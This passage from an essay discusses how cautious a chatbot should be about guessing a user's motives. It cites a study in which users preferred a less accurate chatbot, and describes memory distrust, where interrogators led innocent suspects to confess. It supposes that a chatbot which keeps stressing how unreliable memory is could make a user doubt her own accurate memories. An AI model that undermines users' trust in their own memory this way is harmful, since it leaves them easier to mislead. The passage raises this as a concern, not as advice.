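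How cautious a chatbot should be probably depends on how the person will use its answer. If Nora is merely curious, a wrong guess about her motive does her little harm. If she is about to turn down a job because of that guess, the chatbot should say that she may have left because of the commute, even if she finds that answer less satisfying. Naveed and Fain's participants liked the accurate chatbot less than the others, so a company that competes for users has a reason to avoid this kind of caution.

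Too much doubt can also make people easier to mislead. In 1982 Gisli Gudjonsson and James MacKeith described *memory distrust*, in which people lose confidence in their own memories and rely on what others tell them. Some innocent suspects have confessed because memory distrust let interrogators persuade them that they had committed a crime and must have forgotten it. A chatbot that keeps reminding Nora how unreliable memory is could make her distrust her own. She remembers the public corrections well and has no reason to doubt that memory, but if she starts to, she may ask the chatbot what really happened.
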